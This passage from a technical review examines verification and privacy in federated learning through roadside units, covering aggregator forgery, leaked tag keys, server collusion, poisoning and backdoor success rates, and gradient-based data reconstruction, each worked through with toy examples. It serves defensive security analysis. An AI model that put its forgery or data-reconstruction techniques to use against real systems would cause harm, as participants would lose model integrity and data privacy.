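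This absence is weak evidence of honesty, because participants in an ordinary system can't detect a false sum. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about poisoning: a provider whose model reaches 80% can't know that it could have reached 85%. The best-known deployments are also weak evidence about hired aggregators, because Google trains Gboard's models and Apple trains Siri's, and neither has an obvious reason to spoil its own product. An RSU operator paid per round is in a different position, and no one seems to have published audits of such operators.

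The evidence on poisoning is better but also indirect, because the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of attacks. The larger literature on poisoning is not proof that participants cheat more often than aggregators do.

### One vehicle that gives away the key

In the simplest tag schemes, all vehicles compute their tags with the same secret key. If vehicle C gives the key (7, 11) to the RSU, the RSU can add (11, −7), an error whose tag is 0, and every vehicle accepts (20, 5) instead of (9, 12). The honest vehicles can't tell who leaked the key, because every vehicle has it.

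The RSU can also choose most of the error freely. In a model with a million parameters, it can set the errors in 999,999 of them to any values and use the last one to bring the tag back to zero. That last error might be conspicuously large, but the RSU could probably spread the correction over many parameters in small amounts.

The more vehicles share a key, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each vehicle independently has a 0.01% chance of being compromised, the figure Shejwalkar and colleagues use for model poisoning. The chance that at least one key holder is compromised is then 0.1% for 10 vehicles, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A compromise rate that seems harmless for model poisoning can therefore expose a key shared by a whole fleet. The leak does damage only if the aggregator is also dishonest, but an attacker who controls the aggregator needs to compromise only one vehicle.

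Schemes that use public hashes, such as the repaired VeriFL, have no shared key to leak, but they need much slower arithmetic. Other researchers have therefore looked for a way to keep the fast tags.

### Choosing the key after the aggregator has answered

In EIFL, the vehicles derive the key from the aggregator's own answer:

1. Each vehicle masks its update, signs it and sends it to the RSU. The RSU adds up the masked updates and sends the masked total to everyone.
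2. Each vehicle hashes the masked total and expands the hash into a list of numbers V, one for each parameter. All the vehicles get the same V.
3. Each vehicle computes the tag of its own update with V as the key, masks and signs the tag, and sends it to the others through the RSU.
4. The vehicles remove the masks from the total and the tags, then check that the total's tag equals the sum of the individual tags.

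Suppose the correct masked total gives V = (7, 11). If the RSU adds (11, −7) to the total, the hash changes and V becomes, say, (5, 3). The error's tag is then 55 − 21 = 34, so the check fails. V doesn't have to be secret, because the RSU commits to an answer before the vehicles use V.

However, the RSU can also compute V, which allows an attack that a secret key would prevent. Before answering, it can try false totals, computing the V each would produce, until it finds one where the error's tag is zero. In arithmetic modulo 101, that takes about 101 attempts on average. The security proof by Liao and colleagues assumes that the attacker can only search through all possible model vectors, which overstates the difficulty. The difficulty depends on the range of values that V and the tags can take. Numbers of about 60 bits are enough in the dual-server scheme, where a forger has to guess without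 seeing the key. EIFL needs considerably longer numbers because its attacker can test guesses in private.

The check takes little computation. With 100 participants and 100,000 parameters, it took each participant about 0.17 seconds on a desktop computer, out of roughly 8.8 seconds for the whole protocol. Generating and removing masks took most of the rest. Verification added 7.8 kilobytes to the roughly 940 kilobytes of data per participant.

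The main extra data transfer occurs when a vehicle leaves after sending its update but before sending its tag. The total then includes an update without a tag, so the RSU must send that vehicle's masked update to all the others, which subtract it. Based on the reported data volumes, each missing vehicle adds about 300 kilobytes to every remaining vehicle's download. If five of the 100 leave at this point, each remaining vehicle downloads about 1.5 megabytes more, which exceeds what the entire protocol normally transfers per participant.

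In the earlier VCD-FL scheme, participants also choose the secret after the aggregation, but they must agree on it by messaging each other directly. Each participant also sends the others a commitment as long as its update, so with 100 participants and 100,000 parameters, each would receive 9.9 million numbers in commitments alone. VCD-FL also needs a trusted authority to hand out the initial secrets. Both VCD-FL and EIFL hide the finished model from the server. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the encryption and decryption for this took 31 seconds in VCD-FL and 4 milliseconds in EIFL.

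Gao and colleagues compute the commitments by multiplying each block of the update by a singular matrix, which has no inverse. This prevents anyone from recovering a unique update from its commitment, but it also means that different updates can have the same commitment. With the matrix rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), for example, (3, 5) and (5, 4) both give (13, 26). The commitment can't detect every change on its own, so VCD-FL adds a second check, which fits polynomials through the parameters and an extra test value.

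### A vehicle that lies for the aggregator

Choosing the key late solves the problem of a leaked key, but a vehicle can still help a dishonest RSU by reporting a false tag. In the EIFL example, the RSU has added (11, −7) to the total and V is (5, 3). Vehicle C's update is (2, 6), so its tag should be 10 + 18 = 28. If C reports 62 instead, the extra 34 equals the error's tag, and everyone accepts the wrong total, (20, 5).

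Liao and colleagues exclude this case because earlier work had shown that verification is infeasible when participants lie to help the server. They cite *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees* (Gordon, Katz and colleagues, 2015), which studies clients who give an untrusted server a joint computation. In the example, a tag of 62 is exactly what C would have reported if its update had been (13, −1), which would make the correct total (20, 5). The other vehicles can't see C's update, so they can't distinguish a false sum from a correct sum that includes a strange update.

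This limits what "collusion-resistant" can mean in claims like those for VCD-FL. If C has to commit to its update before the RSU answers, C can't change the update afterwards, and the RSU can't alter the contributions of A and B. But C can still commit to (13, −1) from the start. The collusion then amounts to ordinary poisoning, and the remedy is to limit how much one vehicle can contribute. A maximum length of 7 would accept all three honest updates in the example and reject (13, −1), whose length is about 13.

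A system whose participants may collude therefore needs both kinds of defence. *BVDFed* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes one combination, in which robust aggregation limits harmful updates and a separate check on the result withstands collusion by up to a set number of participants.

### Two servers hired from one supplier

Splitting the work between two servers helps only if they don't collude. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* assumes they don't. It also excludes forgery by a server that colludes with a user, for the same reason as EIFL.

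Suppose vehicle A splits its update (3, 5) into (60, 20) for one server and (44, 86) for the other. Each part looks random, but adding them modulo 101 gives (3, 5). An operator that controls both servers can therefore recover every vehicle's update. It also has both halves of the verification key, so it can forge totals that pass the vehicles' check. The vehicles could not detect either from the messages they receive.

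If both servers are hired from one supplier, even an honest one, an attacker may get into both by stealing one administrator's password or finding a flaw in software that both run. If each server has a 1% chance of a break-in per year and the two are independent, the chance that both are broken into in the same year is 0.01%. With a shared administrator account, it is close to 1%, hardly better than with a single server.

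Contracting with two different companies doesn't guarantee that their servers are independent, since both may rent machines from the same cloud provider or use the same maintenance contractor. A carmaker that buys such a service should ask who owns each server, who can log in to it, where it runs and who supplies its software, because none of this can be verified from the cryptography.

### Relays and vehicles that pool what they see

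Theoretical work gives exact limits on how many parties can collude before secure aggregation through relays, such as RSUs, leaks private data. *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each vehicle divides its masked data among n relays. Each message is only 1/n the size of the update, the smallest size possible.

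With ten vehicles and ten RSUs arranged in a ring, and each vehicle in contact with three neighbouring RSUs, the paper's formula allows any group of up to nine colluders that includes between one and seven RSUs. For example, one RSU can collude with eight vehicles, or seven RSUs with two vehicles, without learning anything about the other vehicles' updates. If eight RSUs collude, no scheme can keep the messages this small and stay secure, because the two honest RSUs would carry at most two-thirds of the information in the sum and the other eight would learn at least a third of it.

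In the general version of this protection, each vehicle holds a random key as long as its update, and a trusted party has to generate and distribute all the keys. Xu and colleagues show that shorter keys suffice for some ring-shaped networks with one colluding relay.

*Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2024) proves that if each vehicle reaches only one RSU, secure aggregation becomes impossible once an RSU can collude with all the vehicles at the other RSUs. With ten RSUs and ten vehicles at each, an RSU would have to collude with 90 vehicles.

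Dropouts lower this limit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion* that the surviving vehicles must outnumber the colluders the scheme is built to withstand. If at least eight of the ten RSUs stay connected, with at least six vehicles each, the network can withstand up to 47 colluders. But the second message each vehicle sends to recover from dropouts grows steeply near the limit. It must be at least 1/8 the size of the vehicle's update if the scheme is built to withstand no colluders, 1/4 the size for 24 colluders, and six times the size for 47.

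These results concern privacy only. Both models let relays pool what they see but assume they combine the messages correctly, so the results don't establish how many colluders it takes to forge a sum. Xu and colleagues assume a trusted server, while Li and colleagues let vehicles collude with the server or with one relay, but not both at once. Neither model therefore covers the likely case of a city that runs its RSUs and its cloud server under one administrator.

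### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would come from auditing hired aggregators by recomputing randomly chosen sums. If 10,000 audited sums from a group of RSUs contained no errors, the true error rate would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The pattern of any errors might show whether they came from faulty memory, skipped work or deliberate changes.

For poisoning, a carmaker could publish how many updates its filters reject and what an investigation of the vehicles that sent them found. Tests should also use groups of about ten vehicles and let attackers choose where and when they take part, because existing production studies assume large populations and random selection. If simply limiting the length of each update still kept the damage small under those conditions, the case for more elaborate screening would be much weaker.

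Collusion is harder to measure, but security testers could try to extract a shared tag key from a production car, or to reach both servers of a dual-server system with one stolen account. A single success would rule out the design they tested.

Audits can show how often nodes are lazy or faulty, but they can't rule out sabotage, because a malicious node can behave honestly for 10,000 rounds and attack in the next one.

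## Disagreement over whether updates can be hidden and screened at once

Designers who trust neither the vehicles nor the aggregator would want to both screen and hide the updates, but these aims conflict. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and a median needs every vehicle's value for each parameter, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the aggregator. If five vehicles send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10, the aggregator sees only the sum, −6, and can't tell whether one vehicle sent −10 or all five sent −1.2.

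Many systems give up either hiding updates or screening them. Most tag schemes do no screening, and in the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the aggregator can read every update. Attested hardware avoids the conflict by running the screening where the operator can't read the updates, but only if the hardware resists attack. Several research groups say that cryptography can now hide and screen updates at once with reasonable overhead. Their protocols differ in what they screen for and which parties must be trusted.

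### How an update can reveal training data

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and a vehicle computes the gradient of the squared error on one example. If the prediction is too high by e, the gradient is 2e·x₁ for w₁, 2e·x₂ for w₂ and 2e for b. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives x₁ and x₂, the vehicle's private data. For instance, a gradient of (6, 10, 2) reveals the inputs (3, 5).

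An update computed from many examples over several training steps mixes the inputs, so an attacker has to search for data that would produce a similar update. *PRoVeFL* notes that such reconstruction works especially well with few participants or sparse updates. Other attacks determine whether a particular record was in the training data, or whether the data has some sensitive property. A roadside unit (RSU) that serves ten vehicles therefore has good reason to hide their updates, but without screening, any one of those vehicles could ruin the model.

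### Computing distances on secret shares

One solution is to split each update between two servers, as the dual-server tag scheme does, and have them compute the distances together. Suppose the updates of vehicles A and B are (3, 5) and (4, 1). Each server subtracts its share of B's update from its share of A's, which gives the servers shares of the difference, (−1, 4). The squared distance, 17, is harder to compute because squaring a number split into s₁ and s₂ produces the term 2s₁s₂, and neither server has both factors.

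To square a hidden number x, the servers use a random number a prepared in advance, with both a and a² split between them. They reveal e = x − a, which looks random, and compute shares of

x² = a² + 2ea + e²

If x = 4 and a = 30, then e is 75 modulo 101. The three terms are 92, 56 and 70, and their sum is 16 modulo 101.

The servers need one such multiplication per parameter for each pair of updates, or about 5.5 billion for 32 participants and 11 million parameters. In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that a single round of Multi-Krum at that size took about four hours, and the servers exchanged about 16 terabytes. With 16 participants and 266,000 parameters, a round took 107 seconds, and the servers exchanged 92 gigabytes. Preparing the random numbers accounted for most of the time and nearly all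 of the data.

One server is enough if the participants exchange shares with one another, as in the earlier BREA protocol, but the participants then have to do most of the private computation. Joo and colleagues list two more protocols that combine privacy with robustness: RFLPA and ByzSecAgg, which uses coded computing and commitments. They object that such protocols add special verification steps to secure aggregation and aren't designed for sign-based voting.

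### Comparing shorter versions of the updates

Zhang and colleagues propose a much faster system called ABBR. Both servers generate the same table of random plus and minus signs. For each column of the table, each server adds or subtracts its own shares of the parameters according to the signs, without contacting the other server. For the difference (−1, 4), the signs (+, +) give 3 and the signs (+, −) give −5. The squares of these results, 9 and 25, average 17, which is the true squared distance.

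One column gives an unreliable estimate, so the system uses 1,599 columns for ten participants, regardless of the model's size. The estimate for any given pair has at least a 94% chance of being within 10% of the true squared distance. With 32 participants and 11 million parameters, private Multi-Krum took about 130 seconds instead of four hours, and the data fell from 16 terabytes to 3.7 gigabytes. With 128 participants, it took 876 seconds and used 86 gigabytes of data.

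The servers use the short versions only to decide which updates to accept, then add up the full-length ones. If an accepted update is longer than the median length, they shorten it to about the length of the shortest update. This shortening helps when the screening fails. In one test, a rule called FoolsGold accepted every malicious update with and without ABBR. The attackers' backdoor worked 92% of the time without ABBR and 2.7% with it, because ABBR had shortened their updates. For the other three rules, ABBR made little difference to accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests without the private computation.

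The signs must stay secret until the vehicles have sent their updates. A vehicle that knows a column's signs are (+, +) can add (1,000, −1,000) to its update without changing the result for that column. Because there are 11 million parameters and only a few thousand columns, it could easily find large changes that don't affect any column. The length limit wouldn't catch them, because the servers also measure length on the short versions. ABBR assumes that neither server leaks the signs to a participant. It also assumes that both follow the protocol, so nothing prevents a server from returning a false sum. Medians and trimmed means don't work with ABBR because the short versions mix different parameters.

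### Allowing one server to cheat

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) also uses two servers but allows one of them to be malicious. Each value x is split between the servers, along with a tag αx and the key α. A server that alters its share of x must also alter the tag to match, which it is very unlikely to do correctly without the other server's share of the key. These tags resemble the linear tags that vehicles can use to check a sum, but they also cover the multiplications and comparisons needed for screening. If a check fails, the honest server stops the round, so a dishonest server can block a new model but can't falsify it.

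The screening is simpler than Krum. The servers limit the size of each parameter and reject any update that is longer than average. They then multiply each update by a hidden 1 or 0, so neither server learns which updates failed. Jiang and colleagues hide the results because an attacker who saw which updates passed could work out the limit by trial and error.

But the average is a poor limit because attackers can raise it. If eight vehicles send updates of length 7, a ninth sends one of length 100 and a tenth one of length 1,000, the average is about 116, so the servers reject the tenth update but accept the ninth. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of limit to other work and didn't test the screening against attacks. They also acknowledge that length limits miss some backdoors.

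A round with 818,000 parameters and four participants took 6.3 seconds and 2.6 gigabytes in the faster version of the protocol. In this version every participant learns the whole key α, so one dishonest participant can give it to a dishonest server. The slower version withstands this collusion but took 96 seconds and 108 gigabytes. Neither time includes preparing the random numbers.

### Having participants prove their own weights

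Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, move the screening to the participants, who can work on their own updates unencrypted. The system uses the FLTrust rule:

1. The first server computes a reference update from a small clean dataset and sends it to the participants with an encryption key.
2. Each participant computes the cosine similarity between its update and the reference. This is its weight, or 0 if the similarity is negative.
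3. The participant rescales its update to the length of the reference, multiplies it by the weight and encrypts it. It sends this and the encrypted weight to the second server, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule.
4. The second server rejects participants whose proofs are invalid and adds up the rest without decrypting anything.
5. The first server decrypts the two totals and divides the weighted sum by the total weight.

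Rescaling prevents attacks that rely on very long updates. If the reference is (3, 5), the update (3,000, 5,000) gets a weight of 1, but rescaling shrinks it to (3, 5). The update (−40, −30) gets a weight of 0. But a participant could submit the reference itself and get full weight, as with the benchmark model in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*.

With 304,000 parameters and two participants, a round took about 166 seconds, nearly all of it for encryption and decryption. Encryption also increased the size of each upload from about 9.7 to 128 megabytes. Fan and colleagues tested up to 128 participants, but only with 19,000 parameters.

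The proof took 8.4 seconds to produce on a desktop processor. This is surprisingly fast for a proof that should also cover 304,000 encryptions, since each would need many constraints. Checking took about 0.75 seconds at every model size, although it should take longer to compare a proof with a larger encrypted update. The detailed steps also list the reference as the only public input. The proof Fan and colleagues timed therefore probably covered only the weight calculation. If so, a participant could prove the weight of a harmless update and send a different one.

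No proof covers the servers' work, and the two servers together could decrypt every update.

### Screening and checking under encryption

PRoVeFL is designed to do more than the other protocols. It hides the updates, supports many screening rules and lets the servers check one another, as long as at least one server is honest. The servers share a decryption key that works only if all of them take part. Each vehicle multiplies its parameters by a secret random number r, the same for everyone in the round, and encrypts the results. For a trimmed mean, the servers decrypt only the masked differences r·(u_i − u_j), where u_i is vehicle i's value for a parameter. The servers can sort the values from these differences because multiplying by a positive r doesn't change the order.

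The amount of data needed depends heavily on the rule. For 100,000 parameters and ten participants, Krum needed 0.11 gigabytes and the trimmed mean 0.06. With 200 participants, Krum needed 26 gigabytes, the trimmed mean 5.9 and FLTrust 0.5. The paper reports speeds up to 100 times those of Prio and 10 times those of ELSA, two earlier systems, but these comparisons use a simple size limit instead of Krum.

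There seem to be serious gaps in the privacy protection. Each vehicle publishes g^u for every parameter u, where g is a public number, so that the servers can check one another. As with VeriFL's original hashes, this lets anyone test guesses of u. A parameter rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could compute g^u for all of them and look up every parameter of every update. Pedersen commitments prevent this by including a random factor.

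The masked differences can also reveal the vehicles' values. If two colluding vehicles know that their values for some parameter differ by 2, and a dishonest server sees a masked difference of 14, then r is 7 and the server can work out every other vehicle's values. To prevent this, *PRoVeFL* adds a small random amount to each masked result. But these amounts have to be smaller than the gaps between the values to preserve their order, so an attacker could still estimate r closely.

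Krum has a further problem that encryption can't solve: publishing its result exposes the one vehicle whose update it selects.

The paper counts the operations needed for verification but doesn't time them. It says this count doesn't depend on the number of participants, yet its steps for Krum check every pair of updates. With ten vehicles, 100,000 parameters and two servers, each server would check 45 pairs for each of 50,000 parameters, or 2.25 million checks in total. At about a millisecond per check, this would take about 38 minutes on one processor core.

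### Voting by sign through RSUs

TierSecAgg, Joo and colleagues' protocol, avoids comparing updates by reducing each one to a set of votes. For each parameter, a vehicle votes +1 to raise it or −1 to lower it. The roadside unit (RSU) takes the majority of its vehicles' votes, and the cloud takes a majority of the RSUs' results. In the tests, the cloud weighted each result by the size of the RSU's group. If four vehicles vote +1 and a fifth has an update of −10, the fifth casts one −1 vote, as it would for an update of −0.1.

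Voting also ignores the size of each update and the number of examples behind it. If three vehicles with 100, 300 and 600 examples have updates of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, their weighted average is −0.01, but the majority votes to raise the parameter. In tests with 30 devices, voting was one to three percentage points more accurate than federated averaging on two image datasets and about four points less accurate on motion-sensor data. A majority of majorities has the same weakness as a median of medians, in that 36 well-placed vehicles out of 100 can decide the result.

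An RSU that saw the total of the votes could learn too much. If three vehicles' votes add up to 3, for instance, all three voted +1. The vehicles therefore split their votes into shares for one another and compute the majority with a polynomial. Three votes can add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, and for these totals

2x³ − x (modulo 5)

gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. The vehicles evaluate the polynomial on their shares, using random numbers prepared in advance as in the squaring method, and the RSU learns only the result. With six vehicles, the RSU can still recover the majority if one vehicle sends a corrupted share and another drops out. A dishonest vote still counts like any other.

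### Checking that an RSU's report is consistent

RSUs might send false results to the cloud, so TierSecAgg protects this link differently. Each RSU multiplies its result by its weight and adds a mask that cancels when the cloud sums all the reports. It then splits the masked value among the RSUs as points on a polynomial. With five RSUs, the polynomial is a straight line. To share the value 4, an RSU might choose the line 4 + 3v and send 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19 to RSUs 1 to 5.

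After the RSUs have sent all their points, the cloud announces a random number χ. Each RSU multiplies the points it received from different senders by different powers of χ, adds up the results and reports the total. If every sender used a straight line, the totals also lie on a straight line. If one RSU sent 7, 10, 13, 16 and 25, which don't lie on a straight line, the totals almost certainly don't either, and the cloud stops the round.

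This check ensures that each RSU has reported one definite value, but it can't show that the value matches the majority of its vehicles' votes. An RSU whose vehicles voted +1 can report −1 and send points that fit perfectly. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this and instead limit its effect. A dishonest RSU can change the total by at most twice its weight. Suppose there are ten RSUs with ten vehicles each, and six report +1 while four report −1, for a total of +20. If two of the six switch to −1, the total becomes −20 and the result changes. If eight report +1 and two report −1, the same attack lowers the total from +60 to +20 and the result stays the same.

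Joo and colleagues simulated such attacks on the motion-sensor data with ten RSUs. When three of them sent false but consistent reports, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 91.6% reached without an attack. When three sent inconsistent points, the cloud stopped every round, and accuracy was only 18.9%, close to guessing among six classes. Accuracy would have been 90.1% without the check, so the check caused most of the loss.

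Accuracy was unaffected when only one or two RSUs sent inconsistent points, but the simulation assumed that the cloud could recover the correct values. The basic protocol would have stopped those rounds too. Joo and colleagues describe a way to identify and exclude the offending RSU, which would solve this problem, but they didn't test it.

With 455,000 parameters, six RSUs and 30 devices, the default version sends about 74 megabytes per round, plus about 1.15 gigabytes to prepare the random numbers.

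### Combinations not yet tested on larger models

The table compares the five protocols. The last column gives the largest model in the timing or cost measurements.

| Protocol | What it hides | What it verifies | Dishonest parties it allows | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABBR, Zhang and colleagues | Individual updates, from both servers | Nothing about the servers' work | Fewer than half of the participants | 11 million parameters, 128 participants |
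| AlphaFL, Jiang and colleagues | Individual updates and which ones failed, from both servers | The length check and the sum | One server, plus participants working with it in the slower version | 818,000 parameters, 4 participants |
| ByzSFL, Fan and colleagues | Individual updates, from both servers unless they collude | Each participant's weight | A minority of participants | 304,000 parameters, 2 participants |
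| *PRoVeFL* | Individual updates, from the servers, but with apparent gaps | The calculations used for screening | All servers but one, plus as many participants as the rule allows | 818,000 parameters, up to 200 participants |
| TierSecAgg, Joo and colleagues | Votes, from the RSU, and each RSU's result, from the cloud | That each RSU reports one consistent value | Fewer than a quarter of the RSUs, and a minority of votes | 455,000 parameters, 30 devices |

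None of the five systems combines screening by distance with protection against a dishonest server on a model of more than a million parameters. Only ABBR was tested on a model that large, but it requires both of its servers to follow the protocol. TierSecAgg is the only one designed for two layers, and it handles votes instead of full updates. None of the five lets a vehicle check the new model for itself, and with AlphaFL or PRoVeFL, the vehicle has to trust that at least one server is honest.

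Combining ABBR with AlphaFL looks promising. Shortening an update takes only additions and subtractions, so the servers could shorten AlphaFL's tags too and still check them. Zhang and colleagues suggest running ABBR on MP-SPDZ, the software that Jiang and colleagues used to build AlphaFL. However, participants would still have to send full updates, because the servers shorten them only after receiving them. If AlphaFL's measured data traffic grows in proportion to model size, submitting one update of 11 million parameters would take about 8 gigabytes, or about 360 gigabytes with protection against collusion between a server and participants.

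## Disagreement over what counts as lightweight at the roadside

A car driving through a city is often near a roadside unit (RSU) for less than a minute, but submitting 8 gigabytes to AlphaFL at 10 Mbit/s would take almost two hours. Many researchers call their verification schemes lightweight, but they have different kinds of overhead in mind. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Zhou uses the word for tags that are quick to compute and take up 8 bytes however large the model is. Gao and colleagues call SealAgg lightweight because participants can disconnect after uploading and the servers need no separate proof. Wu and colleagues use the word for Nautilus, where a check takes 2 milliseconds and covers only 5% of updates.

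A scheme can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Taherpour and Wang's proof of an image network's loss takes 0.095 seconds to check but 665 seconds to produce on a server.

Average proving time can also be misleading when there is a deadline. If a proof takes 4 seconds and is required in one of every 20 rounds, the average is 0.2 seconds per round, but a vehicle that has to produce one needs the full 4 seconds before it drives out of range. Nautilus penalises a missing proof, so an honest vehicle that leaves too soon is treated as if it had cheated.

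### How long a vehicle stays in range

In *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications*, Savarese, Cauchi and colleagues (2026) tested two roadside units on the same pole in Modena, Italy. The unit with external antennas stayed connected up to about 300 m away, giving it a coverage zone of about 600 m, which a car at 60 km/h crosses in about 36 seconds. The other, with its antennas built into a single module, was reliable only up to about 175 m. Buildings and trees blocked part of the signal, as they would in many cities.

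*Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) reports longer ranges for DSRC, a radio standard based on Wi-Fi, and C-V2X, a cellular alternative. *VALISENS* (2025) gives a best case from a test site in Dresden with a clear line of sight. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a straight road past the RSU, a speed of 60 km/h and a steady 10 Mbit/s.

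| Test | Range | Time in range | Data sent in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modena, built-in antennas | 175 m | 21 s | 26 MB |
| Modena, external antennas | 300 m | 36 s | 45 MB |
| Tennessee, DSRC | 427 m (maximum) | 51 s | 64 MB |
| Tennessee, C-V2X | 514 m (maximum) | 62 s | 77 MB |
| Dresden, clear line of sight | Over 1 km (maximum) | 120 s | 150 MB |

The maximum ranges are for short messages, and a large upload would probably fail well short of them. But a car at 30 km/h has twice as long, and a red light could add another half minute.

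Protocols in which vehicles must respond to one another have less time. Suppose ten vehicles enter a 600 m zone three seconds apart, all at 60 km/h. The last arrives 27 seconds after the first, so all ten are in range together for only 9 seconds. The messages themselves add little delay. Savarese and colleagues measured delays of 1 to 4 milliseconds, depending on how the radio encoded the data, for a car close to the pole. Several exchanges add more delay because each one has to wait for the slowest vehicle.

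### How much data a vehicle can send

ResNet-18, the image network used in the Nautilus tests, has about 11.2 million parameters. At 4 bytes each, an update is 44.7 MB and takes about 36 seconds to upload at 10 Mbit/s. The vehicle therefore crosses the whole 600 m zone during the upload alone, before it has downloaded a new model or verified anything.

In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) measured 5G networks in the United States. Upload speeds were below 10 Mbit/s in almost 70% of measurements, below 20 Mbit/s in 80% and below 40 Mbit/s in 90%. Downloads were 8 to 15 times faster because operators design their networks mainly for smartphone users, who download more than they upload.

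Tests under good conditions give much higher figures. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports best-case averages of 47 to 78 Mbit/s on three US networks, and the test vehicle in *VALISENS* reached 65 Mbit/s. At those speeds, the ResNet-18 update takes 5 to 8 seconds. But a remotely driven car would have little capacity left for training. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single 64-beam lidar, a laser scanner that maps the car's surroundings, produces 45.6 Mbit/s of uncompressed data.

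Direct radio to the RSU has limits too. The Wi-Fi-based standard has nominal speeds of 3 to 27 Mbit/s, shared among all vehicles in range. If ten vehicles share 10 Mbit/s, uploading from all ten takes about six minutes. Savarese and colleagues tested a 2 Mbit/s stream, about what a low-resolution video needs, but didn't measure the maximum speed.

### The five approaches in one budget

The table applies the same budget to an example of each approach. The times and data volumes are mostly calculated for 11.2 million parameters at 10 Mbit/s, assuming they grow in proportion to model size. The 3 to 5 seconds for a Nautilus proof and the 2 milliseconds for checking it are reported figures.

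| Approach | Extra upload per vehicle | Upload time, including the update | Extra computing for the vehicle | Work for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening with Krum | None | 36 s | None | About 500 million squared differences for ten vehicles |
| Linear tags (Zhou) | 45 MB, almost all from a longer number format | 72 s | About 10 s, including 5 s to check the total | Two servers add up the updates and tags |
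| Commitments with a public proof (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | 358 MB | 322 s | Making the commitments, plus 29 min for an optional proof that it scaled its update correctly | About 16 min to check a round with 100 vehicles |
| Attested hardware | Almost none | 36 s | A few signature checks, plus encryption | Ordinary aggregation on a suitable processor |
| Spot checks (Wu and colleagues) | A digest, and sometimes a short proof | 36 s before compression | 3 to 5 s in about one round in 20 | About 2 ms per check |

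Screening and Nautilus's spot checks take little time, but neither lets a vehicle confirm that the RSU added up the updates correctly. Linear tags do, if the two servers don't collude.

The tag is tiny, but the masked update sent with it is twice the usual size. Zhou describes the communication as comparable to plain aggregation, yet reports an upload of about 160 kilobytes for 20,000 parameters, or 8 bytes each instead of the usual 4. The scheme also allows a smaller range for the parameters than for the tags. With 32-bit parameters, the upload would return to about 45 MB, and the proven limit on the chance of a successful forgery would be about one in 4 billion.

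The 10-second estimate is scaled up from Zhou's measured time for 20,000 parameters. Computing a tag in that test took about 800 processor cycles per parameter, which is a lot for little more than generating a key value and doing one multiplication. The test ran in Python, and a compiled program would probably be much faster. But a car's processor may be slower than the test server, so the actual time could be well above or below 10 seconds.

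The main problem with one commitment per parameter is the amount of data to send, which faster computing wouldn't reduce. Each commitment takes about 32 bytes, so 11.2 million of them come to 358 MB, eight times the size of the update, and take nearly five minutes to send. The values needed to open them would roughly double the data, unless the vehicle generates them from a short seed that it shares with the aggregator.

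Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this. If the protocol published some intermediate results, such as the average update, it could use vector commitments, which cover many parameters with a single value. But publishing those results would reveal more about the participants' data.

Attested hardware fits the time limit easily, but the lightest form attests a program only once, when it is loaded. *VerifiableFL* (2024) argues that this can't show what happened during later training rounds, when a participant might, for example, skip cleaning its data. Signing each round's result, as an attested RSU could do, adds very little data.

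### Tests on small computers and in vehicles

Most timing tests use laptops, desktops or servers. An early exception is *Malicious-Resistant Non-Interactive Verifiable Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2024), in which Zhu, Gong and colleagues ran their scheme, MRNIVA, on a single-board computer. They believed they were the first to test verifiable aggregation on such a limited device. In MRNIVA, participants jointly compute the result using encrypted logic circuits, without several exchanges of messages. The researchers found it efficient compared with earlier schemes, even though it resists a malicious server.

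The same four researchers later helped design FOVA, another one-message protocol. Zhu and colleagues report that it was up to a thousand times faster than the closest earlier protocols in their tests. But FOVA uses Paillier encryption, which at least doubles the size of the data. Even with perfect packing, a ResNet-18 update with 32-bit numbers would be at least 89 MB and take at least 71 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s.

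*Verifiable secure aggregation scheme for privacy protection in federated learning networks* describes another test on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, in a system with 100 participants. The participants commit to their encrypted updates, wait for the server's result, and then open the commitments together to check it. This would be difficult for vehicles that are in range together for only a few seconds.

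These tests show that verification can run on inexpensive processors, but they used a single-board computer on a desk. In a car, the connection may drop after 36 seconds, and verification has to share the processor with the car's other software.

Wu and colleagues designed Nautilus for vehicles, but tested it on simulated ones using a server's GPU. They give a proof time of 3 to 5 seconds for a vehicle chip, but don't name the chip. Their simulated vehicles perform between 1 and 8 billion operations per second, and training with ten vehicles took 8.7 seconds per round. In that time, even the fastest vehicle could train ResNet-18 on at most a few hundred small images, while an even split of the dataset would give each vehicle 5,000. The training time therefore probably reflects the GPU's speed rather than the simulated vehicles' speed.

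The communication time of 0.99 seconds per round also looks too short. The simulated connections ran at 5 to 50 Mbit/s, and even the fastest would carry only about 6 MB in that time. A copy of the model takes 11 MB at 8 bits per parameter, so the figure probably excludes the download. The scheduler also records each vehicle's expected connection time, but its formula for assigning work doesn't use it.

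There appears to be no published field trial in which moving vehicles trained a shared model through roadside units, with or without verification. The road tests in Modena, Tennessee and Dresden measured radio links, not training.

### Sending fewer numbers

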